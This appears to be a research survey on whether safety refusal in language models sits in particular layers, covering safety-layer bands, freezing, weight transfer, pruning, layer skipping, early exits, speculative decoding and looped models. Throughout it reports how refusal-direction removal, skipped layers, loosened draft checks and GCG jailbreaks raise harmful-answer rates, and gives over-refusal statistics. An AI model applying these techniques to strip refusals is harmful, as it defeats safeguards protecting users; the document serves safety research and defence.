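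$$\Delta_\ell = \text{angle}_\ell(\text{normal, malicious}) - \text{angle}_\ell(\text{normal, normal})$$

In the first few layers, $\Delta_\ell$ is close to zero. It then grows quickly over several layers and levels off. The layers where it grows are the first estimate of the band.

Li, Yao and colleagues repeated the comparison on the base versions of three of the models (Phi-3's developers had not released one) and concluded that safety training creates the band. Weng and colleagues, however, found harm about as easy to read before safety training as after it. The two results may be compatible, because the angle between two states can grow without making them easier for a probe to separate. Suppose a base model's states are (10, −1) for normal questions and (10, 1) for malicious ones. The angle between them is only 11 degrees, but a probe can separate them perfectly using the second number.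 If training changes the states to (10, −5) and (10, 5), the angle grows to 53 degrees and the probe's accuracy stays the same. Safety training may therefore amplify a distinction that the base model already made.

The second stage uses over-refusal, the refusal of harmless questions that contain a dangerous-looking word, such as "How to kill a Python process?" The researchers assembled 731 such questions. They multiplied all the weights in a candidate range of layers by a constant, counted the refusals, then widened the range by one layer and counted again. With a constant above 1, they expected refusals to rise as long as each added layer contributed to safety, then fall once unrelated layers diluted the effect. They therefore placed the upper edge of the band at the layer where refusals peaked. For Phi-3 the constant was 0.8, so they placed the edge where refusals were lowest.

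The dilution argument is the weak point of this method. Scaling a layer's weights is a crude edit. If the query and key weights in an attention layer both grow by a factor of 1.2, the attention scores grow by a factor of at least 1.44. Refusals could start to fall because the scaling has damaged the model, even if the last layer added matters for safety.

Baek, in a talk on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, lists the final ranges.

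| Model | Total layers | Safety layers | Size of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 6–12 | 7 layers |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 6–14 | 9 layers |
| Gemma-2B | 18 | 6–11 | 6 layers |
| Phi-3-mini | 32 | 11–15 | 5 layers |

"Middle" describes the band only loosely, because in every model except Gemma it ends before the halfway point. A system that stopped at layer 16 of 32 would therefore still run the whole band.

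### Freezing the band during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a chat model on new data can weaken its refusals, even when the data look harmless. Li, Yao and colleagues propose freezing the safety layers and training only the rest, a method they call Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning. They tested it with ordinary data, openly harmful data and two kinds of covert attack, one of which plants a hidden trigger. According to Baek, the resulting models gave harmful answers much less often than fully fine-tuned ones and did about as well on the task they were trained for. Baek also points out that the paper covers few models and no strong jailbreaks.

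A lower harmful rate is useful whatever the explanation. But to show that safety sits in the band, it has to be compared with the rate after freezing the same number of layers elsewhere, because freezing any seven layers leaves fewer weights that training on harmful data can change.

Other attempts at freezing have had mixed results. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* that freezing selected neurons also preserved safety in one earlier study, but freezing selected individual weights did not protect against fine-tuning attacks in another.

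### Whether the methods find the same region

Li, Su and colleagues reasoned that if a model has a safety region, a method for finding it should find the same region whichever harmful prompts it uses. They tested this for four published approaches. The first is the search for safety layers. The second scores individual weights by either the change in the model's loss (SNIP) or the change in a layer's output (Wanda). The third, SafeNeuron, scores whole rows or columns of a weight matrix. The fourth, NLSR, looks for important values in LoRA weights, a small set of add-on weights that developers can train instead of the full model.

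For the three approaches that score weights or neurons, they ran the search with ten sets of harmful prompts and measured the overlap of the ten resulting regions as intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|S_0 \cap S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_9|}{|S_0 \cup S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_9|}$$

For example, if one set of prompts picks out weights 1 to 4 and another picks out weights 3 to 6, the two regions share two weights out of six, which gives 0.33. Identical regions would give 1.

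Some weights matter for every kind of question, harmful or not. Li, Su and colleagues therefore also ran each search on harmless prompts and removed the weights it found from the safety regions. If weights 3 and 4 in the example also matter for harmless questions, removing them reduces the overlap to zero.

| Method | What it selects | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap without general-purpose parts |
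|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

These figures are far from 1, but some are far above chance. Ten random selections of 1 percent of a model's weights would have almost no weights in common, whereas SNIP's ten selections of that size in Llama-2-7B had an overlap of 0.29. The last column suggests that much of what the searches repeatedly find is used for understanding questions in general, which a model must do before it can refuse one.

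The overlap also depends on how similar the prompts are. For SafeNeuron in Llama-3-8B, nine of the ten prompt sets came from a single source. Li, Su and colleagues added the sets one by one. When the last set was one of those nine, it reduced the overlap by only 3.3 percent, which made the regions appear to converge. When the last set was the one from a different source, it reduced the overlap by 23.7 percent. A developer who tests a region only on more prompts from the same source could easily mistake an unstable region for a stable one.

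Li, Su and colleagues could reproduce only part of the search for safety layers. In the first stage, nine new sets of malicious questions gave angle curves with the same three phases at nearly the same depths. For the second stage, they had to build their own refusal counter because the original was not available. They used GPT-4 to judge the answers, and its judgments agreed closely with those of a human judge. However, they could not reproduce the original refusal count for Llama-2 or the upper edge of the safety layers in Phi-3.

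They then repeated the scaling with two other sets of harmless questions. In Llama-2, refusals had several peaks, and the possible upper edges were layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, compared with 14 in the original paper. In Llama-3, they were 13, 16 and 28, compared with 12. Phi-3 had no clear minimum on the new questions. There is good evidence that harmful and harmless questions start to diverge in a particular part of the network, but little evidence for the exact edges a developer would need to freeze the right layers.

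They conclude that current methods do not reliably identify a stable safety region. They leave open whether one exists and do not dispute that the methods can work in particular settings. Overlap is also a strict test for freezing, because freezing could work even if the region is only roughly right.

### Moving safety weights into an unaligned model

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from a safety-trained model into an otherwise similar model without that training, and counted how many refusals transferred. This tests the effect of the weights directly rather than ranking them by score. They used two Qwen models with 28 layers each, RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and two Llama models with 32 layers each, saferlhf_ultra_sft and Llama-3.1-8B.

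They kept only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered, so the refusal rate is 0% when nothing is copied and 100% when everything is. The table shows results from their largest test of the Qwen pair and one 30-prompt test of the Llama pair.

| Weights copied | Qwen pair: harmful prompts refused (of 100) | Qwen pair: harmless prompts refused (of 100) | Llama pair: harmful prompts refused (of 30) |
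|---|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle five layers | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower half | 24 | 4 | 18 |
| Upper half | 44 | 7 | 0 |
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 | 21 |

The MLPs account for much more of the refusal behaviour than attention, in both pairs and on all the sets of harmful prompts. This fits Weng and colleagues' finding that safety training makes the MLPs write refusal more strongly. The MLPs also cause over-refusal. In the Qwen pair, they made the model refuse a third of the harmless prompts, although Zong and colleagues had chosen these prompts because the safety-trained model refused them.

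Any single group of five layers has little effect in either pair. In the Llama pair, nearly all of the effect comes from the lower half of the layers, but in the Qwen pair, the upper half transfers almost twice as many refusals as the lower half.

The Llama model refused 18 of 30 prompts even though its upper 16 layers came from the partner model, so those layers could turn the altered signal from below into a refusal without the extra safety training. How surprising this is depends on the partner. If it is the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, from which the safety-trained model descends, its upper layers had already had some refusal training. If it is the plain base model, the copied weights carried general instruction training as well as safety training.

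Zong and colleagues next copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers. In the Qwen pair, layers 8–11 were the most effective single block, producing 13 refusals on the 100 harmful prompts. Layers 20–23 came close, with 11. They stress that when they built up combinations of blocks, starting each time with the most useful one, layers 8–11 came first for every model pair and prompt set, six cases in all.

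That record is weaker than it sounds. On one of the Qwen pair's prompt sets, layers 8–11 tied with four other blocks at three refusals out of 30. In the Llama pair, layers 8–11 produced three refusals across three sets: two on one, one on another and none on the third, where the other blocks also produced none. Zong and colleagues broke ties by counting safe answers that weren't refusals.

The blocks also interact. In the Qwen pair, layers 16–19 alone produced at most seven refusals and layers 8–11 alone produced 13, but together they produced 29. That increase is too large to dismiss, and ranking the blocks by their individual effects would have missed it. Adding a block sometimes reduced refusals. Six of the seven Qwen blocks produced 64 refusals, and adding the last one, layers 0–3, lowered the total to 61. In one test of the Llama pair, going from six blocks to seven lowered refusals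 from eight to four. With so few prompts, some of these drops may be noise.

### Different layers for different harms and languages

*Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines which harmful concepts appear at which depth in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers gave the model harmful requests and used sparse autoencoders to identify the active features. At layer 3 these included features for lying, spying and spoofing, which the researchers interpret as responses to individual words and their immediate context. At layer 7 they included features for hoaxes and for making bombs and guns. Layer 11 had features for fraud, requests for illicit help and hiding evidence, and layer 15 had features for broader concepts, such as illegal activity, hate and evasion.

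If refusal draws on all of these features, a band covering layers 6–12 would include those for bomb-making and fraud but miss some of the broader categories at layer 15. However, the features were selected as representative examples, and they show only that the model represents these concepts. Li, Song and colleagues did not test whether removing the layer 11 features stops the model from refusing requests about fraud.

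They tested the effect on behaviour separately, by scaling the attention and MLP parts of one layer at a time, up and then down, and counting the safe responses to harmful prompts in 18 languages. A layer's sensitivity is the difference between the two counts:

$$S_\ell = |C_\ell^{+} - C_\ell^{-}|$$

Layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B was especially sensitive in many of the languages. Sensitivity also peaked at layers 12–14 in Japanese and Korean, and at layers 18–19 and 29 in Dutch. In all four models tested, the second and third most sensitive layers were close to the first in sensitivity.

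The formula can miss important layers. If a model gives 900 safe responses normally, and 500 whether a layer is scaled up or down, that layer matters but its sensitivity is zero. A high score is therefore better evidence that a layer matters than a low score is that it doesn't, and safety could be spread across more layers than the scores suggest.

### How good the case for a band is

The evidence for such a band is fairly good in the Llama 3 models, because several quite different tests point to the same third of the network, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Li, Yao and colleagues place the band at layers 6–12 in Llama-3-8B, and Arditi and colleagues took their most effective refusal direction in that model from layer 12. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 is the most consistently sensitive to scaling, and Chua and colleagues found the harmfulness and refusal directions most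 closely aligned near layer 12. The weight-copying results for layers 8–11 add a little support, and the much stronger effect of the lower half adds more.

Single layers also have practical uses. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) uses the states at a safety-sensitive layer to find and remove fine-tuning examples that would weaken a model's refusals. Li, Song and colleagues compared this method with their own, which combines several layers, by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the examples each method judged safest. Compared with fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples, the model gave 31.5 percent as many harmful responses with the single-layer method and 31.8 percent as many with the multi-layer method, so one well-chosen layer worked about as well as several for this model.

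The case for a middle band is weaker for Qwen. The same comparison favoured several layers in Qwen3-8B, by 46.5 percent to 56.4 percent, and in Qwen3-32B, by 41.1 percent to 51.9 percent. Zong and colleagues' Qwen pair transferred more refusals from its upper half. Arditi and colleagues' best direction in Qwen-72B was at layer 62 of 80. The neurons that SafeNeuron selects lie mainly in the first several layers.

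Even in Llama, the evidence supports only a modest claim, that the band may be necessary for refusal but its MLPs do not produce refusal on their own. The model's representations of harmful and harmless requests begin to diverge in the lower middle layers, and edits there have unusually large effects. But copying the MLPs of layers 8–11 into the unaligned Llama model produced almost no refusals, while copying all the MLPs produced 21 out of 30 on one prompt set.

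### Why a layer can matter in one test and be replaceable in another

Part of the answer is redundancy. Suppose three layers add 4, 3 and 3 units towards refusal, and the model refuses when the total reaches 6. Deleting any one layer leaves at least 6 units, so the model still refuses. Copying any one layer into an unaligned model adds at most 4, so that model still complies, but copying any two makes it refuse. A researcher who tested the layers only one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them had much to do with refusal. Something similar could explain why single blocks did so little in Zong and colleagues' Llama pair.

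Compensation is slightly different, because a later layer changes what it does when an earlier contribution is missing. If the third layer in the example wrote 5 units whenever the first was absent, deleting the first layer would lower the total only from 10 to 8. Li, Su and colleagues suggest that other neurons may take over similar functions in this way when a developer freezes a supposed safety region, but they did not test it. Weng and colleagues' MLP-resetting experiment in Gemma4-12B also suggests that safety computation is spread over many layers.

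A replication of Arditi and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3.1-8B looked for redundancy. Removing layer 12's refusal direction from every layer made the model comply with 97 of 100 harmful requests. The model also complied with 97 when each layer had its own refusal direction removed instead, and with 98 when this was done to every layer except 12. The experimenter concluded that refusal is spread redundantly across layers and that no single layer is necessary.

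The results show that edits can stop the model refusing without touching layer 12. They are weaker evidence that other layers could do what layer 12 does, because whatever layer 12 adds to the residual stream passes to layer 13, where the next edit can remove it. A better test of redundancy would delete the direction at layer 12 alone, leave every later layer unedited so that it could restore the direction, and measure how often the model still refused.

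The layer where a signal is easiest to find may also differ from the layers whose weights produce it. Removing a direction from the residual stream at layer 12 can erase what layers 5 to 11 added, so a large effect doesn't mean that layer 12's own weights created the signal. A signal measured at the last token may also have formed in a lower layer, at the words of the request.

If a developer freezes layers 6–12 of Llama-3-8B and fine-tunes the rest, the frozen layers' weights stay the same, but their inputs change because layers 0–5 are still being trained. The layers above can also learn not to use the band's output. Freezing can still reduce the damage to safety, as Li, Yao and colleagues found, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will keep refusing harmful requests.

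Stopping a model early raises a different problem because it removes the upper layers. A Llama model cut off at layer 16 would still run its whole safety band with the original weights and inputs. But in Zong and colleagues' experiment, the upper layers could turn the signal from the layers below into refusals, even when those upper layers came from the unaligned partner.

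## Conventional language models decoded early or with layers removed

Researchers have tested how well conventional models still refuse when some layers do not run, by decoding tokens from an earlier layer, deleting layers, or training models to skip them. In some tests the model stops refusing but keeps its other abilities, and in others it still refuses after losing those abilities.

### Reading only the first token early

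In the best-known experiment, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (*Who's asking?*, 2024) studied Llama 2 13B chat, which has 40 layers. They had another language model rewrite 500 blatantly harmful requests to be less obvious, and held out 100 of the rewrites for testing. For each request, they took the state at the end of the prompt from an intermediate layer and passed it straight to the output step, which chose the first token of the answer. The full model wrote every later token. They did this at every other layer from 5 to 39.

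Without any intervention, the model answered 39 of the 100 requests. Intervening at layer 25, the most effective single layer, raised this to 40. Counting a request as answered if it succeeded at any tested layer above 13 gave a total of 55. Ghandeharioun and colleagues concluded that harmful information is present in the earlier layers, that safeguards act in later ones, and that different layers guard against different requests.

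The numbers give this reading little support. One extra answer in 100 is well within chance, and if the main safeguards came after layer 25, bypassing them should have produced many more answers. The pooled figure is hard to compare with the full model's because each request gets 13 tries instead of one. Suppose the 39 requests that the model already answered still succeed, and that at each layer the altered first token has a 2.3 percent chance of turning a refusal into an answer. Over 13 independent tries, about 26 percent of the other 61 requests would succeed at least once, giving the same total of 55. Small random disturbances to the first token could therefore produce the pooled result. A fairer comparison would sample 13 answers per request from the full model and pool them in the same way.

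The scoring was also loose. An automatic rater judged whether the response "either start[s] to answer the prompt, or indicate[s] willingness to answer", so a response that only expressed willingness counted even if nothing useful followed. Human raters often disagreed on this judgment, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.415, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. About a tenth of the rewritten requests had become harmless, so some of the 39 baseline answers were probably not safety failures. Most of the paper concerns a different intervention, steering the model's representation of who the user is, which changed refusals far more than early decoding did.

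### Running the whole answer with layers missing

Azizi and colleagues removed layers from two ordinary 28-layer models as a control for their work on recurrent-depth models. They gave each model 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, discarded answers that repeated themselves too much, and had a judge model label the rest. Their main measure is the refusal gap:

$$D = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmful}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless})$$

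A model scores zero if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. The table gives some of their results, with maths accuracy measured on 120 grade-school word problems.

| Model | Layers kept | Coherent answers to harmful prompts | Maths accuracy | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 0.996 | 0.733 | 0.803 | 0.053 | 0.750 |
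| Qwen3-1.7B | 27 | 0.981 | 0.633 | 0.784 | 0.053 | 0.731 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26 | 0.350 | 0.458 | 0.670 | 0.000 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 0.227 | 0.008 | 0.949 | 0.977 | −0.028 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.985 | 0.445 | 0.540 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 | 0.723 | 0.342 | 0.979 | 0.542 | 0.437 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26 | 0.442 | 0.142 | 0.965 | 0.571 | 0.394 |

With two layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 62.5 percent of its maths accuracy and 89.4 percent of its refusal gap. The 95 percent interval for the difference is 7.5 to 46.8 percentage points. With one layer removed, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept 51 percent of its maths accuracy and 81 percent of its refusal gap. Azizi and colleagues conclude that conventional models lose refusal last, whereas their recurrent-depth models lost it first.

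The Qwen3 result is weaker than it looks, because the refusal gap covers only coherent answers, while maths accuracy counts a garbled answer as wrong. With two layers removed, only 91 of the 260 answers to harmful prompts were coherent enough to pass the filter. As a share of all answers to harmful prompts, coherent refusals fell from 80 percent in the full model to 23 percent in the cut one, a larger fall than in maths accuracy. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with one layer removed, the same share fell from 98 to 71 percent, which is still a smaller fall than in maths accuracy. That model is not an ideal example, though, because it refused 45 percent of the harmless prompts even with all its layers.

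Removing more layers eliminated both abilities. With eight layers gone, Qwen3-1.7B solved under 1 percent of the maths problems, and the judge counted nearly every coherent output as a refusal, whether or not the prompt was harmful. These refusals reflected a failure to produce usable answers rather than greater caution.

In Qwen3-1.7B, harmfulness was readable much earlier than this. Halfway up the stack, a probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.975, but the refusal direction there had a cosine of only 0.115 with the refusal direction at the end of the stack. Azizi and colleagues also compared the probabilities of two sentences, one that begins to comply and a fixed refusal, without generating any text. The full model gave the complying sentence the higher probability on 2.5 percent of harmful prompts. With the last quarter of the layers removed, this rose to 81.5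 percent, while the figure for harmless prompts rose only from 28 to 50 percent. The last quarter of the stack therefore seems to contribute a preference for refusing harmful requests. However, the shortened model could barely write, so removing those layers did not make it useful for harmful tasks.

### Why the two results are compatible

In the early-decoding experiment, the model lost almost none of its ability. The experiment bypassed the upper layers only when choosing the first token, and the full model continued from that token. Qi and colleagues' work on the opening tokens of a response suggests that if the opening isn't a refusal, the model may go on to help, in fluent text.

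When layers are missing, the reduced model processes every token of the prompt and the answer, and each bad token it generates becomes input for the next. The model may lose its tendency to refuse, but it also loses the skill that would make compliance dangerous. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) reports that very early layers produce extremely poor text, often with high confidence in wrong answers, and therefore restricts early exits in 32-layer models to layer 16 onwards.

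Both results can therefore hold. Early decoding can turn a few refusals into answers, but this doesn't show that refusal in general sits in the late layers. A model with missing layers can keep its refusal gap even as its answers become incoherent. The concern for deployment is a system that leaves out late computation but still produces fluent text, which retraining or added components could make possible.

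### Pruned models

Depth pruning permanently deletes the layers that appear to matter least, for example those whose output is most similar to their input. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, pruned four chat models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters and measured six abilities. For safety they used 100 unsafe and 100 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test that includes harmless questions which look dangerous. Their score averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless ones answered:

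$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmful}) + 1 - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{D}{2}$$

A model that never refuses scores 0.5. Subtracting this floor from both models' scores, then dividing the pruned model's result by the original's, gives $D/D_0$, the share of the refusal gap that survives. This share can be compared with the results of Azizi and colleagues. Llama-3.2-1B lost two of its 16 layers and kept 0.39 of its refusal gap and 0.07 of its maths accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost seven of its 28 layers and kept 0.37 of its refusal gap and none of its maths accuracy. Across all four models, between 0.29 and 0.64 of the refusal gap survived, but at most 0.07 of maths accuracy did.

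This supports the view that refusal survives layer deletion better than harder skills do. It offers developers little reassurance, however, because the pruned models still lost 36 to 71 percent of their refusal gap. Some of that loss may come from incoherent output, since Dhoka and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal only if one of 27 set phrases appeared near its start, and so counted gibberish as a failure to refuse.

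Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, tested two pruning methods on the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct. ShortGPT removes layers and LaCo merges them, and each left 24 of the model's 32 layers. The table also includes FlexiDepth and DiffSkip, which learn to skip computation for individual tokens. WildJailbreak is a set of jailbreak prompts, and StrongREJECT is a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | Unsafe answers, StrongREJECT | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Maths accuracy | WildJailbreak answers stuck in a loop |
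|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Llama-3-8B | 8.3% | 0.3% | 4.4% | 70.4% | 0% |
| ShortGPT | 60.4% | 73.2% | 76.8% | 2.1% | 97.9% |
| LaCo | 41.7% | 25.9% | 46.4% | 2.6% | 88.5% |
| FlexiDepth | 41.7% | 1.6% | 12.0% | 65.7% | 4.2% |
| DiffSkip | 31.3% | 2.2% | 12.0% | 63.3% | 91.7% |

Nearly all the WildJailbreak answers from the models pruned with ShortGPT and LaCo got stuck in repetition, and the models could hardly do arithmetic. Azizi and colleagues' filter would probably have removed most of this text before it reached the judge, so the high unsafe rates don't necessarily contradict their controls. The rates show that the pruned models no longer refuse reliably, but they don't measure how often a user would get workable instructions.

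Developers usually repair a pruned model with a short round of fine-tuning, called healing. Dhoka and colleagues drew on six pools of healing data, one of which contained both harmful and harmless prompts, answered by the unpruned model. Healing on only maths and general instructions could restore fluent text without restoring refusals, which would be worse for safety than leaving the model broken. Developers should therefore test a pruned model's safety after healing, on the version that will be deployed.

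### Models trained to skip layers

FlexiDepth is the most informative model in the table because it still works. For each token, a small trained component called the router selects which of layers 17 to 32 to run and which to bypass. FlexiDepth kept 93 percent of the full model's maths accuracy and rarely looped, but its rate of unsafe answers to jailbreaks rose fivefold.

Every token still ran through the first 16 layers, including the band that Li, Yao and colleagues identified in Llama-3-8B. Running that band is evidently not enough to preserve the full model's resistance to jailbreaks. FlexiDepth still declined nearly all of the StrongREJECT requests, so its resistance weakened mostly on the harder cases.

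Li and Harris then switched the skipped layers back on while the model read the prompt (prefill), while it wrote the answer (decoding), or during both.

| Layers restored in FlexiDepth | Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | Unsafe answers, HarmBench | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| During decoding | 36.4% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| During prefill | 9.6% | 5.0% | 27.6% |
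| During both | 7.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |

With every layer restored, the unsafe rate on WildJailbreak returned to about the full model's 8.3 percent. This suggests that skipping layers caused the increase, and that FlexiDepth's training is unlikely to have erased the refusals. Restoring the layers during prefill mattered most. Because the state at the last prompt token also selects the first token of the answer, this partly confirms the expectation that running every layer up to the start of the answer preserves refusals better than running them all only later. However, with only prefill restored, the model refused more than a quarter of the harmless XSTest prompts.

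Some layers had much larger effects than others. In a smaller test where FlexiDepth gave unsafe answers to half the prompts, restoring only layer 18 or only layer 20 during prefill cut that share to 21.9 percent. Restoring layer 23 barely helped, and restoring layer 32 made no difference. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 32 prompts, so the exact ranking of layers may not be reliable.

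FlexiDepth does not appear to first detect harm in the layers it skips. A probe at layer 16 already had an AUC of 0.946, and 62 of 200 harmful prompts registered as dangerous at layer 20 but still got a harmful answer. In one case, the model refused to write a fake news report about a government disaster when it ran layer 21, but wrote the report when it skipped that layer. Such reversals were rare. Skipping one later layer turned a refusal into harmful help in six prompt-and-layer combinations, while 170 refusals did not change. This would be expected if several upper layers contribute to refusal and only some prompts are near the line between refusal and compliance.

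Li and Harris also trained a router on the safety of complete answers, which lowered the unsafe rate on WildJailbreak to 30.2 percent. That is lower than FlexiDepth's rate but still more than three times the full model's.

The pattern also appears in a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to skip whole layers. It solved slightly more maths problems than the original, 72.0 against 70.7 percent, but its rate of unsafe answers on HarmBench rose from 4.4 to 81.1 percent. Li and Harris did not repeat the restoration test on this model, so the training may have weakened its refusals independently of the skipping.

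### Models with trained exits

An exit can also have its own trained output module. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) uses a method called Balcony to add exits at layers 15, 18 and 21 of two 32-layer Llama models. Balcony leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an extra transformer block at each exit to match the full model's predictions on general text.

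They attacked each exit with GCG, which appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly changes them to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. On 50 HarmBench requests, the attack's success rate against Llama-3-8B was 4 percent at layer 15, 12 percent at layers 18 and 21, and 28 percent at full depth. For Llama-2-7B, the rate rose only from 36 percent at layer 15 to 44 percent at full depth.

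The apparent safety of early exits, which FlexiDepth doesn't share, may reflect their low capability. Llama-3-8B's exit at layer 15 scored 31 percent on a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing gives 25, compared with 62 percent for the full model. An exit that understands little is hard to jailbreak into giving a harmful answer that a judge will accept, and Najmuldeen and Mousavi link this model's apparent robustness to its lack of capability at that depth. They don't report how often each exit refuses without an attack, and they describe the underlying models both as pretrained and as safety-aligned. If these were base models with little tendency to refuse, the experiment mainly measured how well each exit could follow the attack.

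LayerSkip, a better-known approach, trains the whole model so that its intermediate layers can produce text. No one appears to have published how often a LayerSkip model refuses harmful requests at its early exits. Results from Balcony and FlexiDepth are poor substitutes, because LayerSkip's training changes the model's own weights, which could move refusal to earlier layers or weaken it.

### Drafting early and checking with the full model

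Speculative decoding saves time without necessarily changing the output. A draft model that uses less compute proposes several tokens, and the full model checks them all in one pass. In self-speculative decoding, the draft comes from the early layers of the same model, so the method doesn't need a second model.

Let $p(x)$ be the draft's probability for a token and $q(x)$ the full model's. The exact version of the method accepts a proposed token with probability

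$$\alpha(x) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right)$$

and after a rejection draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft had made too unlikely, in proportion to $q(x) - p(x)$. Suppose the full model would open with "I" 90 percent of the time and "Sure" 10 percent, while the draft prefers "Sure" by 70 to 30. The draft proposes "Sure" 70 percent of the time, but the check accepts it only one time in seven, so "Sure" begins 10 percent of the answers. Every rejection produces "I", which brings that token back to 90 percent. The arithmetic works for any draft, including one that never refuses.

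Real serving software comes close to this ideal. Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested speculative decoding with the model always picking its most likely token. In 2,859 comparisons with the full model running alone, 91 percent of the outputs matched exactly, and only 10 changed category on an automatic safety check. Kadadekar attributes the differences to rounding. With a draft model trained to prefer harmful answers, all 4,006 outputs were identical to those produced with an ordinary draft model.

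Some systems loosen the check to gain speed. One rule adds a constant to the acceptance probability. In the example above, a constant of 0.3 would make "Sure" begin 31 percent of the answers instead of 10 percent. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six loosened methods across a range of settings, on a scale where 0 is the draft model's performance and 1 is the full model's. With a one-billion-parameter Llama drafting for an eight-billion-parameter one, the average score was 0.92 on maths but 0.68 on resistance to jailbreaks. Jailbreaks succeeded about 34 percent of the time, compared with 8.5 percent for the full model alone.

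Exact checking scored 0.91 on the same jailbreak test, where theory predicts 1. The shortfall is probably noise from rounding, the judge and the sample of 200 prompts. Zhang and colleagues traced most of the damage from loosened checking to the first tokens of the answer. Checking those tokens strictly and later ones loosely cut successful attacks by up to 92 percent and kept nearly all of the speed gain.

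Both studies used a separate, smaller model as the draft, and no published safety test of self-speculative decoding seems to exist. With exact checking, the guarantee should carry over, since it doesn't depend on where the draft comes from. With a loosened check, some of the early layers' own predictions reach the user, and LayerSkip models have not yet been tested for how often those predictions would be refusals.

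## Recurrent-depth models run for fewer loops

Removing a few layers from a conventional model soon ruins its text, which limits the harm the shortened model can do. But a recurrent-depth model can skip half of its computation by running its repeated block for fewer loops, with no change to its weights, and still write fluently. Azizi and colleagues tested whether models still refuse when run for fewer loops, using two released families, Ouro and Huginn.

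### How Ouro and Huginn use their loops

Both families repeat the update $h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x)$, where $f$ is the shared block of layers, $h_k$ is the state after $k$ loops and $x$ is the input. After $r$ loops, the output head takes $h_r$ as input.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Ouro models, in which $f$ is the whole stack of layers. The 1.4-billion-parameter model has 24 layers and the 2.6-billion-parameter model has 48. Training was unstable with eight loops, so the models use four. A token in the smaller model therefore passes through 96 layer steps. Each size comes in a base version and a "Thinking" version with extra training on written reasoning.

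Huginn-0125 repeats only its middle. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, gave it two entry layers $P$, a repeated block $R$ of four layers and two exit layers $C$:

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The starting state $s_0$ is random noise, and every loop receives the encoded input $e$. Geiping and colleagues drew the number of loops at random throughout pre-training, with an average of 32. At 32 loops, Huginn's eight layers run as 132 layer steps.

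### Why an operator would lower the loop count

Each loop is another full pass through the block, so the time per token grows with the loop count. Memory grows too, because standard software stores attention data for every layer in every loop (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro could keep only the last loop's data while writing an answer, with almost no loss on grade-school maths. It still needed the data from all four loops for the prompt.

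The last loop adds little to scores on ordinary benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the smaller base model scores 41.2 percent with one loop, 60.4 with two, 66.7 with three and 67.5 with four.

Ouro can also decide for itself when to stop. After loop $j$, a small exit gate outputs a probability $\lambda_j$ of stopping there, and the model stops at the first loop $t$ where the accumulated probability reaches a threshold $q$:

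$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{t} (1 - \lambda_j) \ge q$$

If the gate outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 after the first three loops, the accumulated probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. The model stops after two loops if the threshold $q$ is 0.5, and after three if it is 0.7. Zhu and colleagues describe $q$ as a setting the operator chooses at deployment, without retraining.

### Keeping broken text out of the safety scores

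Azizi and colleagues used the same prompts as for the Qwen models, 260 harmful and 200 harmless, from three public test sets. They labelled every answer with Qwen3Guard, a four-billion-parameter model for judging safety, and ran a simple check for openings such as "I cannot".

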